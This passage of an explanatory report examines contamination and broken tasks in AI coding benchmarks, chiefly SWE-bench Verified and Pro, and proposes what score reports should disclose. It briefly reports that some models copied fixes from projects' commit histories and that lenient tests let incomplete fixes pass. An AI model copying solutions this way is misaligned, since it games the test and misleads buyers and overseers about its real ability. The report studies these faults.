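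Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but now labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the items contain errors, lower than the 16% that follows from OpenAI's audit. Epoch AI uses 484 items, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. It also blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the bug report, so an agent can't look up the fix. These two measures prevent exposure during the test, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

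Some critics suspected a competitive motive. The Decoder suggested that a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open models, which would give OpenAI a reason to retire it. One Hacker News commenter wondered whether OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. The timing alone makes that seem unlikely, because commenters were already discussing Mythos Preview's score, so OpenAI's article was at least six weeks old by then. OpenAI had also named its own model among the contaminated ones.

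A motive could influence which items a company examines and which examples it publishes. It doesn't change whether a test is fair, and anyone can open the pylint item and see what its tests import. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that readers can't check the verdicts on most of the 138 items because OpenAI did not release them, although it had published every rating in 2024.

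### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and withdrawn

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data, had introduced Pro in September 2025 with 1,865 longer tasks from public, held-out and commercial projects. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, quotes Bing Liu, one of Pro's authors, as saying that the problems OpenAI had found were core motivations for building it. OpenAI's probe also found some contamination in Pro, but less often than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

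The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code. Replacing Pro with DeepSWE changed the order of the leading agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests.

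OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automated filter checked the 731 tasks, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

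Many of the faults had also appeared in the earlier audit, such as narrow tests and unstated requirements. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. This time OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in only 4.1%. An audit that counts such tests is more useful to a buyer, because these tests make a system look better than it is.

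The 30% is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February, but it is still uncertain. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks closely, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspect, and could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view. OpenAI could have tested both possibilities by adding some unflagged tasks to the review, much as METR included human patches in its study of maintainers.

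Here too, a model can still pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may have been undeserved, and others may be correct solutions that happened to satisfy an unfair test.

An audit by Datacurve, the rival company that makes DeepSWE, reached a similar figure. Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch did what the task asked. Noqta (2026) reports that roughly a third of the 789 attempts received the wrong mark. The attempts are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only 30 tasks and the standard error could be as high as about nine points. Datacurve also benefits if people stop using Pro.

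After such findings, a benchmark can be corrected instead of withdrawn. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, recommends using AI systems to audit benchmarks and releasing small corrected versions, as programmers do with software. Testers would then need to rerun models only on the changed tasks. This would work well for a test that wrongly expects two spaces instead of one, and would keep old and new scores comparable. It wouldn't help with exposure, because models may already have seen the corrected items.

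### What developers do about contamination, and what outsiders can check

Most precautions against contamination take place before or during training. A developer can search the training data for benchmark text and delete what it finds. Benchmark authors can make this easier by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every benchmark file. The developer can then discard any document that contains the string. After its February audit, OpenAI advised filtering strictly for canary strings and protecting published datasets with passwords.

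A canary string protects only the copies that contain it. Someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the string out, as will a program that rewords questions for a training set. The fixes in SWE-bench are part of the projects' own code, which never had a canary. Outsiders can ask a finished model to complete the string, and a correct completion is strong evidence that some document containing it was in the training data. A failure is only weak evidence that no such document was there, and the questions may have been in the data either way, since the developer may have removed the string and kept them, or the model may not have memorised the string.

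Outsiders usually cannot verify a developer's claim that it filtered its training data. Even an honest claim is hard to interpret unless the developer also states the filtering method and the training stages it covered. Spiesberger and colleagues could find out how much the filters missed in Olmo 3's data only because that data was public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, describes several other checks, which are run after training. For SWE-bench, a Claude model compared each patch with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had produced the patch from memory. According to an outside summary of the card, titled *SWE-bench*, copied code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce don't count. Anthropic then recalculated the pass rates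 with stricter and looser thresholds for excluding suspected memorisation, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold.

This is better evidence than a single clean-subset score, because the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. It supports the claim that Mythos Preview is better at these tasks than the models Anthropic compared it with. But a model can memorise that a fix needs a parameter called `edit_only` and generate the rest, and a detector that looks for copied text could easily miss that. Removing memorised items also doesn't remove any general benefit from having trained on them. To check the verdicts, an outsider would need the patches and the detector's estimates for each one.

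*Benchmark Contamination* describes two other benchmarks that Anthropic treated differently. Most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, appeared in the training corpus. Anthropic wrote 100 altered versions and found that every model scored slightly higher on them than on the originals, so it reported the CharXiv score. With 100 items, each score has a standard error of up to five points, and the new versions may have been a little easier, so the check can rule out heavy reliance on memorised answers but not a few points of inflation. For MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, many of the images were in the corpus and equivalent replacements were hard to make. Anthropic left that score out because it couldn't estimate how much contamination had affected it.

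Google reported in 2023 that when it trained its first Gemini models for a hundred extra steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, their scores rose noticeably. It concluded that results on this benchmark depend on what the pretraining data contains, and reported only a decontaminated score. Such an experiment gives readers a sense of how much a small amount of exposure could affect scores, but only the developer can run it on a closed model.

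Product announcements usually give little detail about contamination. Ganhotra found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 marked the SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that its screens had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. A buyer can learn from such notes that exposure is possible, but not how many points to subtract from the score.

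Developers also report scores on internal benchmarks, which should be less exposed but are even harder to check. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't disclose what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. Outsiders can't tell from these scores whether the newer model is better at their kind of work, or whether the difference exceeds chance.

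Published benchmark papers omit much of what a reader needs. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they identify the benchmark, describe the testing software, and report the model's settings, the cost and the kinds of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the model. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight. None of the five categories covers contamination, so a paper could score 1.0 without mentioning it.

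### Official guidance and outside assessors

Official guidance covers some of these gaps in general terms. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft deals with choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results and their uncertainty.

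The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is also voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, it calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its examples of good practice include keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings. Developers who sign the code report to the AI Office and have to publish at most a summary, so the office may be able to check claims that a software firm cannot verify.

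Independent assessors could check such claims without making the training data public. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four AI safety organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive training and evaluation data, among other internal resources, as each evaluation requires. With that access, an assessor could search every stage of training for benchmark items. However, the first assessments are meant to examine the models' alignment and OpenAI's safeguards, not contamination.

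The terms would also limit what readers could conclude from a clean result. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. If an assessor searched only the data that a developer selected and found no test items, that would be weak evidence about the rest. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and a contamination report would need to do the same.

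### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a norm for public scores, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Wherever a score appears, it would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which details the tests require but the descriptions omit, the precautions against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record would include a second score for that part. He wants companies to apply the same rule to their internal benchmarks.

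Schmon gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. With an audit trail, the director would at least learn that some tests are unfair and some answers may have been in the training data. The trail would need to be short and clear, since someone who takes a score from a slide is unlikely to read hundreds of item labels. The trail also wouldn't show whether the team's bugs resemble the benchmark's, which would take something closer to his Validity Transfer Report.

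One objection is that a university group with a new benchmark could rarely afford such an audit. The 2024 audit took about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 items, and the audit of Pro took 1,430 from the engineers alone. But OpenAI had already paid for its reviews, and publishing the labels would have cost it little more. Smaller groups could audit a random sample of items and report the margin of error. They could also use AI agents for much of the work, although the agents in OpenAI's audit agreed with the engineers' labels in only 74% of cases and seem to have missed many tests that were too lenient.

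Companies may also object that an audit trail would expose trade secrets. Describing the precautions against leaks in full would reveal what a company trains on, and describing an internal benchmark in full might reveal its customers' tasks. A company could instead publish the number and types of tasks, the review procedure and the error rate, and let an outside assessor confirm them. Readers would have to trust the assessor, but they would no longer depend entirely on the company selling the model.

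The objection about publishing test items is harder to answer, because an audit trail can cause contamination. A public note that the pylint tests require a function called `get_annotation` gives a model what it needs to pass that item. Following Ganhotra's norm strictly would mean publishing these hidden requirements, which could make a benchmark less useful for later models. One compromise is to publish each faulty item's ID and type of fault while the benchmark is in use, and the details when it is retired. Anyone could then recalculate a score without the faulty items if the developer also published which items its model passed. For a private benchmark, the owner could publish the procedures and totals and give the item-level records only to assessors.

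Once an organization has withdrawn a benchmark, as OpenAI has with both versions of SWE-bench, it has much less reason to withhold the labels showing which items are sound. Other testers still use these benchmarks, and years of published scores depend on them. Researchers could use the labels to estimate how much past progress came from sound items.

### What a score report must contain

A reader can judge the inference from a score to performance in use only if the report includes the following:

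- **The test:** the benchmark's version, how its authors chose the items, which items the tester left out and why, and the results for each type of task.
- **The system:** the exact model and provider, the scaffold and tools, network access, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and tokens.
- **The marking:** how many items someone audited, how they chose them, the faults as a share of the whole benchmark, and whether each kind of fault raises or lowers scores.
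- **Exposure:** the training cutoff, which stages of training the developer searched and by what method, and how often that method finds test items that are known to be there.
- **The effect of exposure:** an estimated range in percentage points, with the evidence for it, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it.
- **Uncertainty and access:** the margin of error, who carried out the checks, what data they could see, and which item-level results others can use to repeat the analysis.
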